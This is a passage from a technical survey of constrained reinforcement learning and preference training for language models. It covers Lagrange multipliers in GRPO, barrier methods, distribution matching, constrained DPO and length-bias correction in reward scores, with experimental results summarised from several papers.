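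In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) showed that combining the reward and bias signals before standardising them is equivalent to standardising them separately and using different weights. The reward gets a weight of $\sigma_r/\sigma_S$ instead of 1, and the bias gets $\lambda\sigma_\phi/\sigma_S$ instead of $\lambda$. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on $\lambda$, changing one multiplier also changes the weights on the reward and every other constraint.

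Suppose all the responses in a group are correct and earn the same reward, but their lengths differ. Then $S_i$ varies only through $-\lambda\phi_i$, its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_\phi$, and dividing by it cancels $\lambda$. A multiplier of 0.0001 therefore penalises length as strongly as a multiplier of 1. In a group whose responses all have the same bias, the reward has its full effect however large the multiplier is. Standardising the reward and the bias separately makes the penalty on length in the first group proportional to $\lambda$, as it should be.

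A drawback of separate standardisation is that $\lambda$ becomes a penalty per standard deviation within a group, so a group whose answers run from 398 to 402 tokens gets as much pressure on length as one whose answers run from 100 to 700. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. As a result, the final multiplier can't be read as reward per token.

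They compared the two versions on three tasks. In a small simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery at most 1% of the time. When they combined the signals before standardising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. In a separate sweep of fixed weights, a weight of just 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated lava visits. Standardising each signal separately let the rates rise towards the permitted 1%, and training varied less across five random seeds. An agent that stays far below its bound is safe, but it gives up reward it could have earned within the bound.

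The second task was driving, with Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Girgis and colleagues required the planned route to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the right direction, each in 99% of cases. They also made all the weights, including the reward's, sum to 1. When they combined the signals first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero. Yet the policy still missed the target and kept improving on progress along the route, which was part of the reward. The cancellation described above is a likely cause, because the reward would have returned to full strength in any group where every route complied or every route failed.

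Separate standardisation raised compliance with that constraint from 88.7% to 92.8% on real test scenes, still short of 99%. Compliance was 95.7% on collisions and 98.9% on direction, so the better of the two versions missed all three targets. Some of the shortfall may come from the test scenes, which the benchmark selects for difficulty.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, they swapped the usual roles. The reward favoured short answers, while correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer had minimum levels:

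| Qwen2.5 model | Combined first | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% correct, 247 tokens | 71.2% correct, 293 tokens |
| 3 billion | 75.1% correct, 335 tokens | 80.2% correct, 350 tokens |
| 7 billion | 73.1% correct, 120 tokens | 88.7% correct, 257 tokens |

At 7 billion parameters, combining first produced a model that shortened its answers at the expense of the constraint. A constrained version of PPO, which doesn't use the group comparison, got 89.1% correct at that size with 328 tokens. At 3 billion it did poorly, with 64.2% correct and 753 tokens, so the results don't show that one algorithm is best at every size.

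### Whether the multiplier has to adapt

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the spatial layout of images, rewarding only correct, properly formatted answers. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

They then set minimum levels for three measures during training. Reasoning had to agree with the answer in at least 95% of cases, a judge model had to rate at least 95% of its statements about the image as correct, and a score for how well it located objects had to average at least 0.7. Each multiplier started at 1, moved with a step size of 0.05 and could not exceed 5. The first two measures counted only responses with correct answers, so that the policy could not meet the requirements with wrong answers backed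 by coherent reasoning.

Contradictions fell to 1.7% and accuracy reached 67.2%. With ordinary GRPO, adding measures of consistency and object location to the reward reduced contradictions only to 4.2%, with accuracy at 65.0%. Multiplying the reward by these measures worked much worse, with 19.6% contradictions and 63.5% accuracy.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on adaptation. With separate standardisation and all three multipliers fixed at 1, contradictions were 1.1% and accuracy was 66.3%. Adapting the multipliers added 0.8 points of accuracy and allowed slightly more contradictions. This trade is expected because an adaptive multiplier falls once its requirement is met, whereas a fixed weight continues to push contradictions down. The gain is modest for the added complexity, and a developer who happens to start with good weights may not notice it.

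The experiment also did not show that the bounds held. On the test questions, the judge rated 86.0% of statements about the image as correct, below the required 95%. Kancheti and colleagues used a different judge model (GPT-5.4) and different questions for the test than for training, so the shortfall could come from the policy, the judge or the questions.

Adapting the multiplier made a much larger difference in Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues' *AP-GRPO* (2026). They used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to work out from recordings what people with speech disorders meant to say. The constraint required the output to keep the words a speech recogniser had picked up clearly, with an average coverage score of at least 95%. On recordings of people with severe speech impairments, the word error rate was 0.493 with no constraint, 0.470 with the multiplier fixed at 1.0 and 0.289 with an adaptive multiplier.

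Oddly, the adaptive multiplier in that experiment oscillated around 1.0, the same value as the fixed one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the variation itself helps because the multiplier rises when the policy drops clear words, then falls so the policy can work on the unclear parts. They may be right, but they tested only one fixed value above zero, and testing several would have made a stronger comparison. The two experiments support adaptive multipliers but don't show how much they improve on a well-chosen fixed penalty.

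### When the best multiplier gives the best policy

Alternating updates search for the lowest value of the dual function, $D^\star$. They find the best policy within the bound only if $D^\star$ equals $P^\star$, the best objective that the network can reach while meeting the bound. The difference between $D^\star$ and $P^\star$ is the *duality gap*. The earlier example of minimising $\cos x$ with a limit on $\sin x$ has a gap. A procedure that solved this example exactly for each multiplier would jump between the two ends of the range as the multiplier crossed 1, and would never stop at the solution.

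Language models avoid most of this problem if their networks are flexible enough. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, prove that

$$0\;\le\; D^\star-P^\star\;\le\;\big(\beta+B+B\,\lVert\lambda^\star_\nu\rVert_1\big)\,\nu$$

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The reward and each constraint's distance from its bound always lie between $-B$ and $B$.
- For any policy whatever, some setting of the network's weights comes within $\nu$ of it on every prompt, both in the total difference between their probabilities and in their KL divergence from the reference model.
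- Some setting of the weights meets every constraint with a margin larger than $B\nu$. This is Slater's condition with a minimum size for the margin.

The term $\lVert\lambda^\star_\nu\rVert_1$ is the sum of the best multipliers for the same problem with every bound tightened by $B\nu$. If $B=1$, $\beta=0.05$, $\nu=0.01$ and the multipliers sum to 2, the gap is at most about 0.03.

The proof starts from the convex case described earlier, in which training could choose any distribution and there would be no gap. Chen and colleagues tighten the bounds by $B\nu$, take the best distribution for this stricter problem, and replace it with the nearest policy that the network can represent. The replacement may raise the bias by up to $B\nu$, so the policy still meets the original bounds. It worsens the objective by at most $(B+\beta)\nu$. Tightening the bounds worsens the objective by at most $B\nu$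 times the sum of the multipliers, because each multiplier measures how fast the best achievable objective worsens as its bound tightens. Adding the two amounts gives the result.

The theorem's usefulness then depends on $\nu$, which Chen and colleagues do not measure. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in total probability, so a $\nu$ near 1 would make the theorem almost uninformative. The assumption covers every possible policy, including ones no developer would want, and a network with fixed capacity may be far from satisfying it. The theorem also compares optimal values. It doesn't guarantee that a finite run of GRPO finds them, or that the last policy in a run is as good as the average over the run.

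They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate questions into database queries. The reward was 1 for a correct result, and each of five constraints, such as correct format and a query that runs, had to hold 95% of the time. On the development set of Spider, a standard benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.0% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for their reproduction of a method with hand-designed rewards. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods scored 85.2% and 83.3%. Constraints can therefore replace hand-tuned weights on this task without losing accuracy, but the experiments didn't test the gap.

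### Failures and their signs

Most problems show up in three curves: the measured bias, the multiplier and the reward.

| Failure | Sign in the training log |
|---|---|
| Oscillation | Bias and multiplier both swing, and the multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the bias |
| Multiplier stuck at its ceiling | The multiplier stays at its cap while the bias levels off above the bound |
| Overshoot | The bias falls far below the bound and the reward drops, while the multiplier is still high |
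| Noisy estimates | The multiplier jumps from batch to batch, while the bias on a large, fixed set of prompts hardly moves |

The update rule causes oscillation. The multiplier adds up all past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the bias is above the bound, even if the bias is falling fast. It peaks just as the bias crosses the bound, when the policy needs no further correction. The bias then drops too low, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this quarter-cycle lag between the bias and the multiplier as typical of a badly tuned controller that responds only to accumulated error.

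Their remedy comes from control engineering. With $\Delta_k$ for the violation at update $k$, they make the multiplier depend on the current violation and its recent change as well as the running total:

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}\Delta_j+K_D\,(\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1})\Big)$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each part, and the basic update uses only $K_I$. For the four batches above, setting both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.5 and $K_D$ to 0 gives multipliers of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.19. The multiplier now starts higher and begins to fall while the average is still above 400. In the equations of motion, the $K_P$ term acts like friction on a swinging weight.

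Stooke and colleagues found that this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations, but they tested it on simulated robots. It is still unknown whether the same settings suit language models. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) warns that popular techniques for ordinary minimisation can make oscillation and overshoot worse when applied to multipliers.

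A multiplier can reach its cap because the bound is infeasible or the cap is too low. GRPO adds a third cause, which is that all the responses in a group can have the same bias score. Subtracting the group mean then leaves zero, so raising the multiplier has no effect. This often happens with yes-or-no features. For example, if a bound limits the share of responses longer than 1,000 tokens and all eight responses to a prompt exceed that length, the policy learns nothing from the bound on that prompt.

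Kancheti and colleagues propose separate standardisation for such constant scores, but a constant signal vanishes whether or not it is standardised separately. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded only the preservation of clear words. The candidates scored almost alike, and the model hardly improved on its starting point. It's therefore worth logging the share of groups in which the bias doesn't vary. If that share is high, a graded score or larger and more varied groups will help more than a higher cap.

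Overshoot is most likely when training starts far from the bound. Suppose the policy averages 800 tokens for the first ten updates, with the same bound and step size as before. Each update adds 0.5 to the multiplier, which reaches 5. If the average then drops to 200 tokens, each update subtracts 0.25, so the multiplier takes 20 updates to return to zero. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this build-up for tight constraints and unsafe starting policies, and replaces the running total with a weighted average that gradually forgets old violations.

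That stops the build-up, but if it takes steady pressure to hold the policy at its bound, the bias settles a little above it. This happens because the average decays to zero once the policy is exactly at the bound, and the multiplier decays with it. For example, if holding the average length at 400 tokens takes a multiplier of 0.5, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ add up to 5, the relative violation settles near 0.1, which is a length of 440 tokens. The true figure is somewhat lower, because holding the length at 440 takes a little less pressure. Starting with a loose bound and tightening it in stages avoids the build-up without this side effect.

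The multiplier is noisy because each update uses the mean of a single batch. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 250 tokens, the mean of 64 independent responses has a standard error of about 31. At a step size of 0.5, chance alone will then move the multiplier by about 0.04 per update, even if the policy averages exactly 400 tokens. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the mean of a GRPO batch of 64 has a larger standard error than this. A few extremely long responses can also dominate the mean, and *LACONIC* clips its length cost.

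Rates are even noisier. For a hallucination rate of 10%, the standard error on 64 responses is almost 4 percentage points, which is over a third of the bound. An error of that size moves the multiplier by about 0.19. Kancheti and colleagues skipped a multiplier update when fewer than 8 responses in a batch were relevant to the constraint. With exactly 8, the measured rate can be 100% or 87.5% but nothing in between, so a policy at the required 95% always measures as either perfect or at least 7.5 points short.

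Random errors in the measured average also push the multiplier up when the true average is just inside the bound. The multiplier can rise from zero but can't fall below it, so these errors don't cancel out. Training then penalizes the policy even though it already meets the constraint.

Averaging the bias over several batches or using a smaller step size reduces all of these effects, but it also slows the response to real violations. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, and that a slow multiplier may let the policy violate the constraint for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. If a developer only cares about the finished model, the only harm from those violations is lost training time.

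## Barriers, target distributions and constrained preference training

Training with an adaptive multiplier requires tuning the multiplier's step size and drawing new samples from the policy for each policy update. Other methods avoid one or both of these requirements. A barrier method calculates the weight on a constraint from the current distance to the bound. Distributional control determines the ideal distribution before training the policy. Constrained versions of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) train on stored pairs of responses.

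### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier is a penalty that grows as the policy approaches a bound, even while the policy still satisfies it. Dhillon and colleagues use one to train L3Ms (Lagrange Large Language Models). They combine the constraints with supervised fine-tuning, so the main objective is to minimize the average negative log-probability per token of the responses in the training data. The constraints apply to responses the model generates during training.

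Let $z=\bar\phi(\pi)-b$ be the amount by which the average exceeds the bound, which is negative when the policy has room to spare. The barrier term is

$$B_\mu(z)=\begin{cases}-\mu\log(-z) & \text{if } z\le-\mu^2\\[4pt] \dfrac{z}{\mu}+\mu-2\mu\log\mu & \text{if } z>-\mu^2\end{cases}$$

A plain logarithm has no value once the policy breaks its bound, so training could only start from a policy that already complies. Here a straight line with slope $1/\mu$ takes over just inside the bound. Training minimises the fine-tuning loss plus the average of the barrier terms over all $k$ constraints. The slope of each term then acts as a multiplier:

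$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{\mu}{k\,\max(-z_i,\;\mu^2)}$$

With one constraint and $\mu=0.01$, a policy 50 tokens inside its bound gets a multiplier of 0.0002 per token. The multiplier rises to 0.002 at 5 tokens inside the bound and to 100 for any violation. It depends only on the current distance from the bound, so past violations don't accumulate.

A small $\mu$ enforces the bound closely, but it makes the barrier so steep that training becomes unstable if $\mu$ starts that small. The textbook remedy is to minimise the objective fully at one value of $\mu$, reduce $\mu$, and repeat. Dhillon and colleagues instead take a single gradient step at each value, reducing $\mu$ exponentially from 1 to $10^{-6}$ over the run.

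The earlier example with answers of 200 and 600 tokens and a bound of 400 shows what the schedule does. If the same barrier replaces the multiplier there, the best policy at each strength has these values:

| $\mu$ | Average length (tokens) | Implied multiplier per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 0.0054 |
| 0.1 | 348 | 0.0019 |
| 0.01 | 393 | 0.00134 |
| 0.001 | 399 | 0.00126 |

The average approaches the bound from below, and the multiplier approaches 0.00125, the value found earlier. If a run stops while $\mu$ is still large, the answers are shorter and the reward is lower than the bound requires.

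Late in a run, even a slight violation gets a very large weight (500,000 with two constraints and $\mu=10^{-6}$). Gradient clipping keeps this weight from dominating the update. At each step, Dhillon and colleagues flip a coin to choose between the fine-tuning loss and the constraints, and they clip the two gradients separately. They also compute the distance to the bound from a moving average over batches to reduce noise.

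They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with a large set of instructional conversations, requiring the average response length to lie within a band:

| Required average (tokens) | Achieved average | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–100 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 100–150 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |
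| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 87.5–100 | 92.7 | 0.809 |
| 100–112.5 | 104.8 | 0.810 |
| 112.5–125 | 117.3 | 0.810 |

All ten averages fall within their bands on test prompts. Dhillon and colleagues call the loss "perplexity", but that word usually means the exponential of the loss. By the usual definition, the worst perplexity is 2.25, compared with 2.24 without a requirement.

This is good evidence that the bands hold and weaker evidence that they do no harm. The loss measures how well the model predicts the responses in the dataset, not the quality of the shorter answers it now writes. A model with a low band listed only the names when asked for the four main types of macromolecules, while one with a high band added what each type does. Someone would have to rate such answers to find out what the shorter ones lose.

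Dhillon and colleagues also compared barriers with learned multipliers, using minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods met the minimums. For the three pairs of minimums tried with both, the learned multipliers overshot the minimums and had a loss of 0.822 to 0.825, compared with 0.814 to 0.820 for barriers. The gap is small, and better tuning might close it, since they found the learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

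The method has no convergence proof for language models, though proofs exist for simpler problems, such as keeping each variable within fixed limits. An infeasible bound is also harder to recognise than with an adaptive multiplier, because the weight on any violated constraint grows on schedule as $\mu$ shrinks. The developer has to watch the measured average rather than the weight.

The constraint uses fresh samples, so it stays accurate as the policy changes. The fine-tuning loss uses a fixed dataset and does not adapt in this way. If the band is 50 to 75 tokens and the responses in the dataset are twice as long, the two parts of the objective conflict throughout the run.

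A barrier is a sensible choice for a developer who is already doing supervised fine-tuning and whose multipliers oscillate. The version Dhillon and colleagues use also saves memory, because it has no KL term and so needs no reference model. An adaptive multiplier is better when the developer doesn't know the length of the run in advance, because the barrier's schedule for $\mu$ depends on it.

### Matching a target distribution

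Sometimes the developer likes the original model except for one biased feature. Khalifa and colleagues then define the ideal model as the closest distribution to the original that has the required averages. If $a(x)$ is the original model's probability for a text $x$, and $m_i$ is the required average of feature $\phi_i$, the target is

$$p=\arg\min_{c}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim c}[\phi_i(x)]=m_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

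When the requirements are feasible, this distribution is unique and has the form

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive $\lambda_i$ makes its feature more common and a negative one makes it rarer. A requirement that every text have some feature is the limiting case in which $\lambda_i$ goes to infinity.

Their main test of social bias used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the target was 50%. Moving from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so $\lambda$ is about 2.5. The target distribution corrects only the share of women. Every biography of a woman is multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If most of the women in the original model's biographies are singers and actresses, the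 same is true under the target distribution.

The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but nobody can sample from it directly. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy to imitate it:

1. Sample texts from the original model and weight each by $\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x))$. Adjust the $\lambda_i$ until the weighted averages match the targets.
2. Sample texts from a proposal model $q$, which is at first a copy of the original.
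3. Raise the log-probability of each sampled text under the policy in proportion to $P(x)/q(x)$, where $P$ is the target without the factor $1/Z$.
4. Estimate whether the policy is now closer to the target than the proposal is. If so, make the policy the new proposal. Return to step 2.

The weights in step 3 correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. On average, the update is the same as supervised training on texts from $p$.

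The trained model wrote about women in 36.7% of its biographies according to the results table, or 35.6% according to the text. Either figure is a large improvement on 7.4% but well short of 50%. Part of the shortfall could come from the target itself, because Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting $\lambda$ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows a single share to be off by up to 10 percentage points.

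In another run they set targets for four professions at once:

| Topic | Original share | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The two reductions came much closer to their targets than the two increases. This is encouraging for bias bounds, which are usually meant to make something rarer, although the sports share would still exceed a strict 10% limit.

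Making a rare kind of text more common is difficult because the proposal seldom produces the texts that matter most. For the gender target, 1,000 biographies from the original model carry about as much information as 270 from the target would, by the usual formula for effective sample size. When Khalifa and colleagues required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, the original model wrote about scientists only 1.2% of the time, so about 12 of every 1,000 samples carried any weight, and perhaps one of those was about a woman. After training, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. Replacing the proposal as the policy improves helps only once the policy has started to produce the rare texts.

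Training on a fixed reward can also make a model repeat itself. Khalifa and colleagues also required every text to sound very positive, and compared their method with PPO plus a KL penalty. Of 10,000 texts sampled from the PPO model, nearly 8,000 were copies of just two sentences. The examples they show from their own method each appeared only once. Across 17 such tasks, PPO met the requirements slightly more often, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable.

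Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, where $\pi^\star$ is the exact solution given earlier. Reward training therefore has a target distribution, like distribution matching.

The best policy within a bias bound is therefore also the policy within that bound closest to the unconstrained optimum. A developer could train on the reward first, treat the result as the original model, and then apply distributional control. If both stages reached their optimum, this would give the same policy as using a multiplier.

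Korbak and colleagues' theorem suggests that a reward can express a requirement such as "half of the texts mention women", although they also write that it can't, because it scores one text at a time. A fixed reward of $2.5\beta$ for each biography of a woman has the same target distribution as the gender experiment. The difficulty is finding the number 2.5. Step 1 finds it, and an adaptive multiplier could too.

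They improve the method in practice by subtracting $Z\,\pi(x)/q(x)$ from the weight in step 3. The average update stays the same, but texts that the policy produces too often now lose probability directly, and the updates are less noisy. In experiments on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), policies trained this way came closer to their targets and met the requirements slightly better, especially with small batches.

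The guarantee covers the target distribution, not the trained policy. Knowing the target is still useful because the developer can estimate how far the policy is from it. An adaptive multiplier provides no such target for comparison. The method suits requirements on the share of outputs with some feature, particularly when there is no reward to maximise. For an upper bound, the developer keeps the model unchanged if it already complies and otherwise sets the target share equal to the bound.

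This approach fits an assistant less well. The experiments generated text without prompts, whereas an assistant has a different $Z$ for every prompt. Without a correction for this, some prompts would count far more than others in training. The evidence also comes from GPT-2, which is very small by current standards.

### Constraints in preference data

DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable relative to the other, compared with the reference model, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on the exact solution from earlier, in which a response's reward equals $\beta\log\big(\pi^\star(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels within a pair. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, the loss is

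$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

A bound doesn't fit into this directly. Annotators compare responses for helpfulness or for harm, but the Lagrangian calls for comparisons on $r-\lambda\phi$, and $\lambda$ changes during training. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this by relabelling the pairs. Their method, Constrained DPO, has four steps:

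1. Score each stored response once for reward and for bias.
2. In each pair, mark the response with the higher $r-\lambda\phi$ as preferred.
3. Train the policy with DPO on these labels.
4. Sample new responses from the policy, measure their average bias, and raise or lower $\lambda$. Return to step 2.

At the end, they keep the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Liu and colleagues bounded harmfulness, using a learned cost model, and set the limit at 0. Starting from Llama-2-7B with 15,000 pairs, the multiplier settled near 0.4:

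| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Constrained DPO met the limit and kept about two-thirds of the reward of ordinary DPO. Its advantage over Safe RLHF is harder to interpret, because the Safe RLHF model, Beaver-v1, started from a different model, Alpaca-7B, and went far below the limit. The same reward and cost models produced both the training labels and the test scores.

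The bound applies to the average cost, so it has the weakness described earlier. Costs for the $\lambda=0.4$ model have a standard deviation of 16.7, so if they are spread evenly around their average, almost half the responses still score as harmful. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, this model gave instructions, while the $\lambda=1$ model explained how to import goods legally.

Liu and colleagues prove that step 3 finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, given enough data and labels drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. In practice they always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, which takes less work but breaks the assumption about random labels. In the example with answers of 200 and 600 tokens and rewards of 0.5 and 1.0, a multiplier of 0.001 puts the long answer ahead by 0.1. Random labels would favour it 52.5% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$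 the policy would pick it 55% of the time. Under the shortcut the long answer wins every comparison, so DPO keeps pushing its probability towards 100%. Once the multiplier passes 0.00125, every label flips and DPO favours the short answer instead. In a real dataset, pairs flip at different multipliers, so the reversal is less abrupt.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* changes the loss and keeps the labels as they are. Its method needs two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm (or whatever bias the developer wants to bound). It first trains a model $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs. The difference in reward between two responses can then be computed by taking the log of the ratio of $\pi_r$'s probability to the reference model's for each response and subtracting one from the other.

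The next stage trains the policy on the harm pairs. Substituting $\pi_r$ into the Lagrangian solution makes the original reference model cancel, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{s}\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^{s}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{h}\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^{h}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^{h}$ is the more harmful response and $y^{s}$ the less harmful one. This is the ordinary DPO loss with the helpful model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger multiplier lets the policy move further from the helpful model to reduce harm. When $\lambda=0$ the formula has no value, but the solution is simply $\pi_r$.

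To update $\lambda$, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy and asks annotators whether each is safe. As in Safe RLHF, these labels set the zero point of the cost scale. The final output is a random choice among the policies from all the rounds.

The paper proves that this output comes close to the best achievable objective and nearly meets the bound, with errors that shrink as rounds, safety judgements and comparisons increase. The proof assumes that both kinds of comparison follow the Bradley–Terry model, that scores have known limits, and that some policy meets the bound with a margin. It also treats every response as a separate case, so its error terms grow with the number of possible prompt–response pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token responses. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but a developer can't use it to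 estimate how far a real model might exceed its bound.

The experiments, on Alpaca-7B, also depart from the algorithm in the proof. One version fixes $\lambda$ at a value between 1 and 4, so it applies a penalty but doesn't enforce a bound. It needs two trained models, compared with three for Safe RLHF. The adaptive version starts from the model with $\lambda=2$ and uses an existing cost model in place of the annotators. After less than an hour of further training, it scored much better than its starting point. On the main safety test, a later Safe RLHF model (Beaver-v3) still did better than either version, but it used much more memory.

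Stored pairs become less useful as the policy moves away from them. Suppose the responses in the data have 150 to 400 tokens, and the policy has drifted to an average of 800. Step 4 of Constrained DPO detects the violation and raises $\lambda$, so the shorter response is labelled as preferred in more of the pairs. Once it is preferred in all of them, raising $\lambda$ further changes no labels. The data contain no 800-token response to mark as worse, and the policy may or may not generalise from the comparisons it has. In the training log, $\lambda$ keeps rising while the share of pairs that change labels falls to zero.

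The theorem for primal-dual DPO has the same weakness. Some of its error terms become large when the data poorly cover the responses of the best policy or of the policies from each round. The remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. An exploratory version does this in every round and adds a bonus that steers the policy towards responses with few comparisons. Its guarantee does not depend on how well the original data cover the responses, but the experimental comparisons include only the versions with fixed data.

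Constrained DPO suits projects with limited computing resources, since Liu and colleagues ran it on a single 40 GB processor. It also suits cases where the trained policy should stay close to the stored responses. Primal-dual DPO is a better fit when only comparisons are available and training a reward model would take too much memory. When the bias appears mainly in responses missing from the data, reinforcement learning with an adaptive multiplier is safer because it penalises the responses the policy produces.

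## Bounding output length

Length is the easiest of the three proxies to measure, because counting tokens is exact and requires no judge model or labelled answers. But verbosity means using more tokens than an answer needs, and that number depends on the prompt. For example, DeepScaleR-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers, averages 3,019 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 8,140 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 much harder competition problems.

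A limit that ignores this difference lowers accuracy most on the hardest problems. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model once with ordinary GRPO and once with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, a 500-question version of MATH, the limit cut the average output from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, and accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%. On the harder AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%.

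Excessive length has two separate causes. Chat models trained on preferences pad their answers because the reward model scores long answers higher, so a developer can try to correct that bias in the scores. Reasoning models usually train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends only on correctness and has no length bias to correct. They think at length because extra steps sometimes make a correct answer slightly more likely, so the developer has to penalize token use instead.

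### Removing length from reward scores

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model, the average length of its answers to a set of difficult chat prompts doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The accompanying quality gains can be partly illusory. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduces most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

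Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without retraining the reward model. They treat each score as the sum of a part that reflects quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)+h(|y|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in characters and $h$ is the unknown bonus. To estimate $h$ at a given length, they average the scores of all the answers in the dataset that are about that long. A refined version fits a line through the neighbouring answers, with more weight on the nearest ones and less on outliers. The corrected difference between two answers is then

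$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big(\hat h(|y_1|)-\hat h(|y_2|)\big)$$

Suppose a 1,600-character answer scores 1.6 and an 800-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.0. If answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.7, length alone accounts for a difference of 0.8. The long answer scored 0.6 higher, so after the correction the short answer scores 0.2 higher.

The method assumes that the dataset contains enough answers near each length, that the bonus changes gradually with length, and that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. The last assumption is doubtful because longer answers may well be better on average when prompts call for detail, in which case the correction removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bonus in such cases, which leaves the developer to decide how much.

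They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The correction raised benchmark scores by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a flat penalty of 0.001 per character. It also reduced the average absolute correlation between a response's length and its reward from 0.29 to 0.02. The flat penalty reduced that correlation only to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models prefer short answers.

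Next they used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. Each of two starting models trained with each of two reward models, giving these average lengths in characters:

| Starting model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Flat penalty | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
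| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

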